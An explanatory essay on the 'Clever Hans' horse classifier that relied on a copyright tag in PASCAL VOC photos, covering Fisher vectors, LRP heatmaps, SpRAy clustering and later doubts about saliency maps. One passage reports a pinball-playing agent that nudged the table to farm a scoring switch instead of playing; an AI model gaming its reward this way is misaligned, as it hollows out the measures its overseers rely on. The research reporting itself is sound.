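# The horse classifier that read the copyright tag

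## The horse classifier and the copyright tag

An image classifier is a program that determines whether a photograph contains a given kind of object. Researchers usually judge it by its score on photographs not used in its training. One horse classifier, of a type common before deep neural networks became dominant, scored about 80% on a widely used benchmark, nearly as high as a neural network. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) showed that some of its correct answers depended largely on a source tag, a line of copyright text in a lower corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures had such a tag. In later tests, the program failed to detect a horse after the tag was removed, and it classified a sports car as a horse after a tag was added.

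The researchers worked in Berlin and Singapore. Their first author, Sebastian Bach, later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and most of the group returned to the case four years later. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) added further tests and gave the case its current name. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that gives right answers by relying on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the collected data but not where people will use the model. Another common term is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on the benchmark but fails when conditions change.

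### The original Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a schoolteacher in Berlin, believed he had taught his horse Hans to read, spell and do sums. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery. Stumpf's assistant, Oskar Pfungst, then had to find out what the horse was doing.

Pfungst's main idea was to alternate trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. His 1907 book, *Clever Hans*, reports that Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the result, he got 29 of 31. On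 a calendar test, he got 4 of 14 right when the questioner did not know the answers, but his keeper was standing by and knew the dates.

Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he certainly could not. Pfungst then identified the cue by watching von Osten. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner unintentionally jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

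Hans was responding to a real cue, which was present in ordinary performances because his questioners generally knew the answer. More performances of the same kind would only have added to his record, so to expose the cue, Pfungst had to run trials in which it did not accompany the right answer.

### The benchmark and its scoring

The horse classifier was tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* describes how the collection was built. Its organisers, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, downloaded 500,000 pictures from Flickr by keyword search, removed near-duplicates, and had annotators label a random selection at a single "annotation party" in Leeds. They split the labelled pictures into 5,011 for training and 4,952 for testing. Horses appear in 287 of the training images and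 274 of the test images.

The organisers tried to avoid bias. They wanted personal snapshots because nobody had taken those with object recognition in mind, and one organiser checked every annotation afterwards. They did find one small skew, which was that they had too many Christmas trees because they had searched in January and Flickr returned recent pictures first. But their searches did not restrict who had taken a picture, and they did not notice that one source had supplied a good share of the horse pictures.

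For each kind of object, a classifier gives every test image a confidence value, and the organisers rank the images by it. Going down the ranking, precision is the share of images so far that really contain the object, and recall is the share of all the object's images found so far. The score, average precision, is the mean precision at eleven levels of recall:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}} p_{\text{interp}}(r)$$

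where $p_{\text{interp}}(r)$ is the best precision the ranking achieves at any recall of $r$ or more. A perfect ranking scores 100%. A random ranking for horses would score around 5.5%, the share of test images that contain one. Everingham and colleagues point out that the measure penalises a method that finds only one easy subset of the examples, such as cars in side view, however reliably it finds them. That property matters for the source tag.

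### How the classifier works

The Fisher vector classifier turns a photograph into a very long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a public toolkit and reported all its settings.

The program first shrinks the photograph to at most 480 pixels a side and converts it to grey. It then covers the picture with a dense grid of small overlapping patches at four sizes. For each patch, it computes a SIFT descriptor, 128 numbers that record the directions in which brightness changes across the patch, and compresses them to 80.

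The next stage compares the patches with a stock of typical ones. In training, the program fits a mixture model to descriptors from all the training photographs. The model has 256 components, each a bell-shaped cluster with its own weight, centre and spread. They act as a visual vocabulary, although nobody chooses or names the entries. A new patch belongs to each component to some degree. For every component the program records how strongly the patches belong to it, how far they lie from its centre, and how their scatter compares with its spread. The second of these quantities, for a patch descriptor $l$ and a component $k$ with weight $\pi_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$, is

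$$\Psi_{\mu_k}(l) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,\gamma_k(l)\,\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\gamma_k(l)$ is the degree to which the patch belongs to the component. Averaged over all patches, these quantities make up the Fisher vector, which here has about 41,000 entries.

Averaging discards each patch's position in the image. The program recovers some of this information by computing a separate Fisher vector for each of eight regions: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. It joins the eight vectors end to end and rescales the result, which I will call $\phi(x)$ for an image $x$.

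The last stage is a linear support vector machine, which is a yes/no rule. Training sets a weight $w_d$ for each entry of the list and a constant $b$, and the score for "horse" is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_d w_d\,\phi(x)_d$$

A positive score means yes. Each of the twenty objects has its own rule, and the rules work independently, so a picture can get a yes for several objects or for none.

This design does not favour the animal over its surroundings. A line of small print has a distinctive texture, and if it always sits in the same corner, it affects the same entries of the list each time. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that the division into regions made the classifier more likely to base its decisions on fixed parts of the picture, for horses as well as for other objects.

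### The scores

Bach and colleagues compared this classifier with a deep neural network that had already learned from a much larger image collection. Some of their average precision scores on the test set were:

| Object | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% |
| Mean of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% |

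*Analyzing Classifiers* by Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, as published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2016, gives the Fisher mean as 55.99% in a caption. This is a misprint, since the twenty scores beside it average 59.99%.

The neural network was better overall by 12 points, but on horses it led by just over one. The gap was smaller only on chairs and sofas, where both models scored about 50%. Anyone comparing the two on horses alone would have had little reason to prefer either.

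### Finding the tag

Bach and colleagues made the discovery using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output score among the input pixels by working backwards through its layers. They displayed the results as heatmaps. For one horse photograph, the network's heatmap was concentrated on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap had almost all its relevance in the bottom left corner. When the researchers examined that corner closely, they found the source tag. The same corner stood out when they averaged the heatmaps over a random sample of horse images, so the pattern was not limited to one photograph.

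They posted this result as a preprint in December 2015, and published a conference version in 2016 and a fuller account in *Nature Communications* in March 2019. In the 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues report tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse images, in both the training and test sets, and trace them to a single horse-themed online picture repository. By the organisers' image counts, that is roughly 57 training images and 55 test images. The benchmark had been in wide use for eight years before the first report. *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?*, a 2019 press release from SUTD, the Singapore university involved, described the program as a past winner of several international competitions.

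The test score did not reveal the classifier's reliance on the tags because they appeared in both the training and test sets. During the 2007 competition, Everingham and colleagues withheld the test labels so that entrants could not tune their programs to the answers. This guards against one kind of overfitting, but not against reliance on a feature that the training and test pictures share, because a rule that exploits the feature works equally well on both.

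### Editing the tag out, and in

A heatmap suggests which features a model relies on. An editing test checks this by adding or removing one feature and observing whether the answer changes, which is close to what Pfungst did with Hans. In their first report, Bach and colleagues removed the tag from one horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap changed completely, while the network's hardly changed. Bach and colleagues predicted that the classifier's performance would suffer considerably, but gave no figure.

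Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of a horse photograph that the classifier had recognised. The classifier no longer detected a horse, whereas the network's answer barely changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the classifier correctly found no horse. When they added the tag, the classifier detected one.

The car test shows that the horse score turned positive. The paper describes this as a change from "car" to "horse", but each object has its own yes/no rule, so the car score may not have fallen.

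These tests give causal evidence, which heatmaps do not, because only the tag differs between the two versions of a picture. They are single examples, though, and the researchers chose them to illustrate the effect. They show that the tag can decide the answer, but not how often it does so across the 274 test images.

Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horses in the test set into those with a tag and those without, and measured recall in each group. The Fisher vector classifier had considerably higher recall on the tagged horses, while the tag had little effect on the network's recall.

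This comparison covers many more pictures than the editing tests but is less controlled, because pictures from one repository may resemble each other in more than their tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran into this problem with jumping hurdles. The network seemed to do better on pictures that contained them, but its heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Horses photographed head-on in mid-jump make tall, narrow shapes, and the hurdles simply appeared in the same pictures. The tag made no difference to the network, which is some reassurance that the tagged pictures were not simply easier, although pictures can be easy for one kind of model and not for another.

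Editing the tag out of every test image and recomputing average precision would measure the tag's effect directly, but none of the three publications reports that score. At worst, the edit would push the roughly 55 tagged horse images down the ranking. The other 219 would keep their scores because the edit wouldn't change them.

### How much of the score the tag can explain

The image counts allow a rough estimate of the tag's share, which is this report's own calculation. A rule that uses only the tag would rank all tagged images first and put the rest in random order. The estimate assumes that 55 of the 274 test images with horses have tags and that no image without a horse has one, which favors the rule.

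The rule then has perfect precision until it has found 20% of the horses, which covers three of the eleven recall levels (0, 10% and 20%). After that the order is random, with 219 horses among the remaining 4,897 images. Reaching 30% recall, or 82 horses, takes about 660 images in total, a precision of 12%. Precision falls to 7% at 50% recall and 5.5% at 100%. The mean over all eleven levels is about 33%. If slightly fewer than a fifth of the horses have tags, precision at 20% recall is no longer perfect and the mean is closer to 30%.

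The tag alone would give a score of roughly 30%, but the classifier scored 80%. Even if the tag gave perfect precision at three recall levels, precision at the other eight would have to average about 73% to produce the reported score, whereas random ordering would give about 7%. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the model overfitted the benchmark by "relying mainly on the easily identifiable source tag". That is a fair description of what happened on many of the tagged pictures, but it cannot explain the 80% score, because four fifths of the horses had no tag.

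Much of the score must have come from other cues. The organisers' search terms included "jump", "dressage" and "steeplechase", and many of the untagged pictures came from horse shows. In the 2019 analysis, the classifier based some of its decisions on hurdles and others on the horse and rider together. Hurdles, like the copyright tag, are not part of a horse, so much of the remaining score may also have come from context.

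The horses themselves also contributed to the classification. In the 2016 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance of pixels outside an object's bounding box by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, the ratio was 0.40 on horses and 1.08 on boats, where the classifier relied on the water. This measure understates the tag's influence because a few highly relevant pixels in one corner have little effect on the average over a whole background.

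## The case for looking inside the model as well as at its test score

Bach and colleagues concluded from the horse result that "test error does not predict well model quality". Their two models had nearly equal scores on horses but used different rules. The scores did not reveal this difference because the test set had the same tags as the training set. The difference would matter to anyone who used either model on other pictures.

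### Why finer scores did not help

More detailed scores can also miss biased rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues plotted the Fisher vector classifier's score for each of the twenty objects against the neural network's, using a method from a study that compared the vision of humans, monkeys and neural networks. Birds, dogs and sheep stood out because the network did far better on them. The two systems scored about equally on horses, boats and aeroplanes, the three objects for which the Fisher vector classifier had the most clearly biased rules.

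Splitting the horse pictures into tagged and untagged ones does expose the difference, but a researcher can only split by a feature somebody has already thought of. Much of the argument for looking inside the model depends on this limitation. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that a researcher could, in theory, work out a model's rule by testing it on enough variations of its input, but they object that there are far too many variations to try and that real test sets are small and unrepresentative. Pfungst found the cues that the horse Clever Hans was using through experiments alone, but he had an obvious possibility to test, since somebody in the room usually knew the answer. In a photograph, the cue could be any patch of any size.

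Samek and Müller (2019) make the strongest version of the claim in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They write that in the extreme case a single test image is enough to reveal the reliance on the tag, whereas the usual evaluation needs a large test set. The image must have a tag, but tagged images are not hard to find. If a fifth of the horse pictures have tags, ten chosen at random will include at least one tagged picture about 89% of the time.

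The same reasoning applies outside photography. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network that had learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps assigned no relevance to the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table, gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty, so that the ball repeatedly passed over a scoring switch. The score was legitimate under the game's rules, but it did not measure skill at pinball as people play it. The heatmaps made this strategy quick to spot, although a log of the network's moves would probably have shown it too.

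Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the researchers, wanted to keep systems with "suspect problem-solving strategies" out of medical diagnosis and safety-critical uses, where a failure outside the benchmark could hurt someone. He explained this concern in a press release from the Bernstein Network (2019), a German neuroscience network.

### How LRP divides a score among pixels

LRP divides the Fisher vector classifier's score first among the numbers in the Fisher vector, then among the image patches, then among the pixels. Bach and colleagues worked out the rules for each step.

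**From the score to the list.** The score is a weighted sum, so each entry's share is simply the term it adds. If the list has $n$ entries (about 330,000 here, counting all eight regions), the relevance of entry $d$ is

$$R_d = w_d\,\phi(x)_d + \frac{b}{n}$$

The constant $b$ belongs to no particular entry, so the method spreads it evenly.

**From the list to the patches.** Each entry is built up from contributions by many patches. If $m_d(l)$ is the amount that patch $l$ contributes to entry $d$, the patch receives the same fraction of that entry's relevance:

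$$R_l = \sum_d R_d\,\frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'} m_d(l')}$$

Where no patch contributes anything to an entry, the patches share its relevance equally.

**From the patches to the pixels.** A descriptor summarises a whole patch, and nothing in it records which pixel mattered most. The method therefore spreads each patch's relevance evenly over the pixels it covers, and a pixel $p$ collects a portion from every patch that contains it:

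$$R_p = \sum_{l \text{ containing } p} \frac{R_l}{|\text{area}(l)|}$$

Each step only divides up what the previous step produced, so the total never changes:

$$\sum_p R_p = \sum_l R_l = \sum_d R_d = f(x)$$

This rule is called conservation. It gives the numbers in a heatmap a definite meaning, as shares of one score.

Relevance can be negative, which means that a part of the picture counts against the object being present. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this with the Fisher vector classifier on several pictures of boats that would count as successes in a test score. The water had positive relevance and the boats themselves had negative relevance, apparently because the boats blocked the view of the water.

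### A worked example

In an invented example, a picture has only two patches, one on the tag and one on the horse, and its list has only two entries. The tag patch contributes $(3, 0)$ and the horse patch contributes $(1, 2)$, so the list is $(4, 2)$. If the weights are $(2, 1)$ and the constant is zero, the score is $2 \times 4 + 1 \times 2 = 10$. This example leaves out the rescaling that the real classifier applies to its list.

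We work backwards from a relevance of 8 for the first entry and 2 for the second. The tag patch supplied three quarters of the first entry and none of the second, so it receives 6. The horse patch supplied the other quarter of the first entry and all of the second, so it receives $2 + 2 = 4$. The two add up to 10. If each patch covers 100 pixels and they do not overlap, every tag pixel gets 0.06 and every horse pixel gets 0.04, so the heatmap is brighter on the tag.

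Deleting the tag patch from this picture would lower the score from 10 to 4, a fall equal to the tag's relevance. The fall and the relevance don't match in the real classifier, which takes the square root of each entry's size and then scales the whole list to a fixed length. There, the same two patches give a score of 2.21, of which the tag receives 1.22, or 55%. Without the tag patch the score is 1.97, only 11% lower, because the rescaling boosts what remains. Relevance describes how the existing score divides up but doesn't predict how far it would fall if someone removed part of the picture, which is one reason the editing tests matter.

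Conservation does not hold exactly in practice either. Contributions to the Fisher vector can be positive or negative, so they may nearly cancel. The formula for the patches then divides by a number close to zero, which can give unimportant patches enormous relevance. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues added a constant, called epsilon, to the size of the denominator. With an epsilon of 1 in the worked example, the tag would receive 4.8 and the horse 2.9, so the relevance would add up to about 7.7 instead of the score of 10. The tag's share would change only slightly, from 60% to 62%.

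They accepted this because the stabilised version did best in a test of heatmap quality. They replaced image patches with random ones, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. It fell faster than when they replaced patches in a random order. This is good evidence that the heatmaps carry some information about the classifier, although beating a random order is not a demanding standard.

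For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately and can follow connections down to single pixels. The network's heatmaps are much sharper than the Fisher vector classifier's, but some of that sharpness comes from the method rather than from what the models rely on.

### Grouping the heatmaps

A person can't check thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups. Someone then only has to inspect a few from each group.

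The procedure first shrinks every heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each square. It then links each heatmap to its most similar neighbours, about six for the horses. If a classifier relies on the same kind of evidence in every picture, the links should join all its heatmaps into one clump. If it uses several distinct rules, the heatmaps should form separate clumps, with many links inside each and few between them.

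To count the clumps, the procedure puts the links into a matrix $W$, with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. It places the number of links each heatmap has on the diagonal of a second matrix $D$, and computes

$$L = D - W$$

The eigenvalues of $L$ are numbers that reflect how well the links connect the whole collection. The number of zeros among them equals the number of completely separate clumps. When a few stray links connect two clumps, one of those zeros rises slightly. So the number of eigenvalues at or near zero, before the jump to larger values, indicates roughly how many clumps there are.

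Four heatmaps, A to D, are enough to show this. If A is linked only to B, and C only to D, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two pairs. Adding a link between B and C changes them to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The second eigenvalue is no longer zero but is still well below the third. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a scaled version of $L$, which let them compare objects that appear in different numbers of images.

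The Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps formed clumps, with jumps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The neural network's heatmaps of the same pictures formed a single mass, as did the photographs themselves. This suggests that the clumps came from the classifier's rules rather than from the pictures. When the researchers ranked all twenty objects by their second eigenvalue for the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second. The ranking directed attention to the right objects, which the comparison of scores did not.

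Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at the four groups and identified a rule for each:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in a portrait-format picture
- detecting a source tag in a landscape-format picture
- detecting wooden hurdles and other features of a riding event.

The two tag groups probably reflect one rule. SpRAy compares heatmaps by where the relevance falls, and a tag occupies a different part of the grid in a tall picture than in a wide one. SpRAy might also put two different rules in one group if they use the same part of the picture, so the number of groups is only a rough guide to the number of rules. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar groups.

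The horse images were also an easy test for SpRAy, because the researchers had already found the tag by eye and knew what the analysis ought to show. A more convincing test would be whether SpRAy could find a shortcut that nobody had noticed.

### The aeroplane borders

SpRAy led the researchers to such a shortcut in the neural network, the model that had seemed sound. The network's heatmaps for aeroplanes fell into unusually distinct groups. In one group, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture, away from the aeroplane.

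The cause was a routine step in preparing the images. The network accepts only square images, and most photographs are not square, so the researchers had filled the gaps by repeating the pixels at the picture's border. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this usually produces smooth blue bands. The researchers had prepared both the training and test pictures this way, and the network had learned to treat smooth bands as a sign of an aeroplane. They had previously looked through heatmaps for all twenty objects without noticing this.

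They then tested the idea by filling the gaps in other ways. On pictures of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than random colours. On pictures without aeroplanes, adding smooth bands of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, and adding noise lowered it. The effect was stronger for bands at the top and bottom than for bands at the sides, which fits the way people photograph things in the sky.

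This is better evidence than the horse editing tests in one respect, because it covers whole sets of pictures, including about 4,700 without an aeroplane. But it measures average changes in a score, not how many aeroplanes the network would miss with different borders. Lapuschkin and colleagues judged that the network "does not dominantly depend on it". They still expected that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false detections.

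The border shortcut may be the most useful result for the case as a whole, because it was in a network that scored 88% on aeroplanes and careful people had already missed it once. The copyright tag is easier to dismiss as a flaw that somebody happened to notice in an old kind of classifier.

### A summary that missed both shortcuts

Looking inside a model does not help much if the results are then reduced to the wrong summary. Bach and colleagues had also tried to measure, with a single number per object, how far each model relied on surroundings. They used the ratio of relevance outside an object's bounding box to relevance inside it:

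$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean positive relevance outside the box}}{\text{mean positive relevance inside the box}}$$

A high ratio means that the model relies heavily on context. Averaged over the pictures of each object, the results included:

| Object | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
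| Mean of all 20 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The ratio reveals the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on water for boats and on sky for aeroplanes, but not its reliance on the copyright tag for horses. Horses rank eighth of the twenty objects, slightly below the mean, so a researcher who used this list to decide where to look would have started with another object.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that relevance averages 1 per pixel inside the box, and that 20,000 pixels outside it have positive relevance. The tag covers 1,000 of them at 5 each, and the rest have 0.2 each. The average outside is then 0.44, so the ratio of outside to inside is also 0.44, even though each tag pixel has five times the relevance of an average pixel inside the box. Only a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag. If the others have a ratio of 0.2, the average ratio for all horse pictures is about 0.25.

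The neural network's result for aeroplanes is a more striking failure. The network had learned the border shortcut for aeroplanes, yet their ratio of 0.09 is the lowest for either model on any object. By this measure, the network was more focused on aeroplanes than on anything else.

Both shortcuts were visible in the heatmaps, but the ratio discards the position of the relevance and mixes the affected pictures with the rest. Averaging the horse heatmaps pixel by pixel revealed the tag because it kept the bottom left corner separate from the rest of the image. SpRAy also preserves position, and it separates different groups of pictures.

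### Checking the test instead

*Gazing into Clever Hans machines* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019), a commentary on the work of Lapuschkin and colleagues, compares these tools to following a person's gaze. People infer much about each other's intentions from where they look, and researchers similarly want to learn how a machine solves a problem from what it attends to. The comparison also suggests a limit, because seeing where someone looks does not always tell you why they are looking there.

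He later helped develop a different approach, which examines the test without looking inside the model. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues found in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024) that simple features can predict the answers in benchmarks for large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. If a crude rule can do well on a benchmark, a high score is weak evidence of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

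Someone could have trained a very simple program on only the bottom corners of the horse pictures. If it had scored well above chance, the benchmark's users would have had reason to suspect a shortcut before anyone built a heatmap. This check takes little computing and works even when a company keeps its model private. But someone still has to guess which simple features to try, and a positive result shows only that a shortcut is available. Users would have had the same reason to suspect the neural network, which hardly used the tag.

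Looking inside can also help where there is no obvious score to check. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, 2024) extended the search to models that learn from data without labels. One of them, PubMedCLIP, represents medical images in a form that other programs can use. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, it correctly treated similar lung X-rays as similar, but largely because they had similar text printed on them. It inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, the general image model it was based on.

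Researchers can try to correct a shortcut once they know about it. Alexander Binder, who worked on the horse study, said in the SUTD press release that explanations could help people remove misleading features from a dataset and decide which new examples to add. For the horse classifier, that would mean cropping out the tags or collecting horse pictures from more sources, then retraining it.

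## The case that a heatmap alone does not show what a model relies on

Bach and colleagues saw that the heatmap highlighted the source tag and inferred that the classifier relied on it. That inference is sound only if the heatmap would have looked different for a classifier that ignored the tag. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training some models that used a watermark as a clue and others that gained nothing from using it. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark in both groups.

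### Three sets of cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, they put a translucent watermark, a logo with a line of text, on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, which made it a useful clue to the animal. In the second, they put it on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They then trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type for images, on each version.

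They scored the models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, and it is 50% for random guessing.

| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
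| On half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The models in the top row had learned the shortcut, since their score fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped being informative. They did better on pictures without a watermark, probably because its absence shifts every picture's score in the same direction and leaves much of the ranking intact.

Clark and colleagues next made heatmaps of each test picture with and without the watermark. They used five methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. One variant, LRP-αβ, is the one that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for their neural network, with the same settings. The other, LRP-ε, has a stabilising constant like the one in the Fisher vector analysis. For each heatmap they calculated

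$$\text{relative relevance} = \frac{\text{mean } |R_p| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean } |R_p| \text{ over all pixels}}$$

where $|R_p|$ is the size of a pixel's relevance, ignoring its sign. A value of 1 means that the watermark's area gets only its fair share. Averaged over cats and dogs, the LRP results were:

| Watermark in training | LRP-αβ, picture without it | LRP-αβ, picture with it | LRP-ε, picture without it | LRP-ε, picture with it |
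|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| On half of each | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| None | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The heatmaps highlighted the watermark most for the models that had never seen one in training, so someone comparing the heatmaps would have suspected the wrong models. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, went from 1.1 to 1.7. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024) had already found that popular explanation methods often do no better than edge detection.

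Across all three kinds of model, the watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative relevance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training, rather than equally common on cats and dogs, explained only 2% or 3%.

That last figure somewhat understates what the heatmaps contain, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the two kinds of model differ mainly on pictures that have it. The published means and standard errors imply that training would explain roughly 15 to 20% of the variation for the LRP variants among watermarked pictures alone. But a user with one model and one heatmap cannot tell whether a value of 2.0 is high without a comparison model already known not to rely on the watermark.

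The models trained without watermarks scored about five points lower when the watermark appeared mostly on dogs, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their answers. A heatmap that highlights it is not clearly a false alarm, because LRP divides up a score and is not guaranteed to identify what a model learned to treat as a clue. The models trained with the watermark on half of each class are better evidence of false alarms, since their AUROC was nearly the same on all three test sets. Even so, Clark and colleagues do not report how much each model's score changed when they added the watermark to a picture, which would have measured its influence directly.

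### Salience and suppressor features

Clark and colleagues attribute the result mainly to visual salience. In their view, the heatmap marks bright or sharply edged parts of a picture as relevant largely regardless of what the model has learned.

To separate the effects of brightness and edges, the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures showed the same things, and the models scored about as well as before. However, LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP now assigned less relevance to the watermark's area when the watermark was present than when it was absent. LRP-αβ and Deconvolution still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that these two methods respond more to edges.

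Part of the reason is probably that LRP-ε multiplies each input by a weight, so a pixel with the value zero gets no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues knew of this problem from Atari games, where the black background has the value zero, and used a different rule for the network's lowest layer there.

The rival explanation that Clark and colleagues tested involves suppressor features. A suppressor tells a model nothing about the answer by itself, but helps it clean up another feature that does. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a small example with two inputs:

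$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A model with inputs $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s is the signal and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance, can recover the signal by computing $x_1 - x_2$. If $s$ is 2 and $d$ is 5, the inputs are 7 and 5, and they contribute $7$ and $-5$ to the output of 2. By absolute value, the second input gets 42% of the relevance, although it contains no information about $s$. A network could treat a translucent watermark the same way, measuring its strength over plain background and subtracting it where it covers the animal.

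*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) showed mathematically that most of the methods it studied give relevance to a suppressor in a simple two-input problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which Klaus-Robert Müller of the horse study co-wrote, had found the same for LRP in simulations. This matters in practice because a model that cancels out a watermark is working properly, and "correcting" it could make it worse.

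Ignoring every feature that is uninformative by itself would not solve the problem because, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out, features can be useless separately but informative together. For example, if the task is to predict whether two coins landed the same way up, seeing only one of them doesn't help.

Suppression does not fit the cat and dog results well. Only models that had seen watermarks in training could have learned to cancel them, yet models that had never seen one gave the watermark the most relevance. Novelty may have added to the effect in those models. Clark and colleagues also accept that informativeness may have contributed a little, because every method gave the watermark slightly more relevance when it had been a useful clue.

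### How far this undermines the horse result

Clark and colleagues describe the horse discovery as two observations, that LRP highlighted the tag and that the tag was more common on pictures of horses. Their experiment gives good reason to doubt that these two facts show that the classifier relied on the tag. But their account leaves out the image edits. Adding the tag to a picture of a car made the classifier detect a horse, and flaws in heatmaps cannot undermine that result because the test does not use them.

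The car picture also counts against suppression. In the small example, adding to the disturbance raises both inputs equally, so $x_1 - x_2$ does not change. A classifier that only cancelled out the tag should have continued to find no horse in the car picture.

The Fisher vector classifier and the neural network received the same horse photograph, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the copyright tag. The tag's salience doesn't easily explain this difference, because if conspicuous print attracted relevance whatever the model, the network's heatmap should have highlighted the tag too.

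The comparison is imperfect, though. The Fisher vector classifier worked on images up to 480 pixels a side, while the researchers shrank the network's images to 256 pixels on the longest side and then cropped them to 227 by 227, so the small print may have been too blurred to stand out. They also used different LRP rules for the two models. This is less of a concern than the difference in resolution, because Clark and colleagues used the network's rule and settings and still found the watermark highlighted in every kind of model.

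The size of the effect also differs. Bach and colleagues reported almost all the relevance in the corner with the tag. The watermark on the cats and dogs covered 12% of the picture, so a relative relevance of 2 gives it about a quarter of the total. Salience that strong would not by itself concentrate relevance as heavily as in the horse heatmap.

The 2026 study by Clark and colleagues ignored whether relevance was positive or negative, so it merged evidence for an answer with evidence against it. If a model treats a watermark as evidence of a dog, the watermark should have positive relevance for "dog", as the tag did for "horse" in the horse heatmaps. Signed heatmaps might separate the models better, and somebody could check this with the public code.

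The tests also covered only one design of neural network. The Fisher vector classifier receives descriptors of how brightness changes across a patch, not the raw brightness, so the reversal with inverted colours may not carry over to it, although a line of print has many edges.

The study seems to have no published reply as of December 2026. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026) still calls shortcut detection by such methods "well established".

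### The earlier dispute over sanity checks

Doubts about heatmaps go back at least to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels, from which a network can learn nothing useful about the objects. A heatmap that reflects the model should change greatly in both cases, but with some methods it barely changed. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods still produced a sensible-looking handwritten zero for a network that could only guess, and only two methods fully passed.

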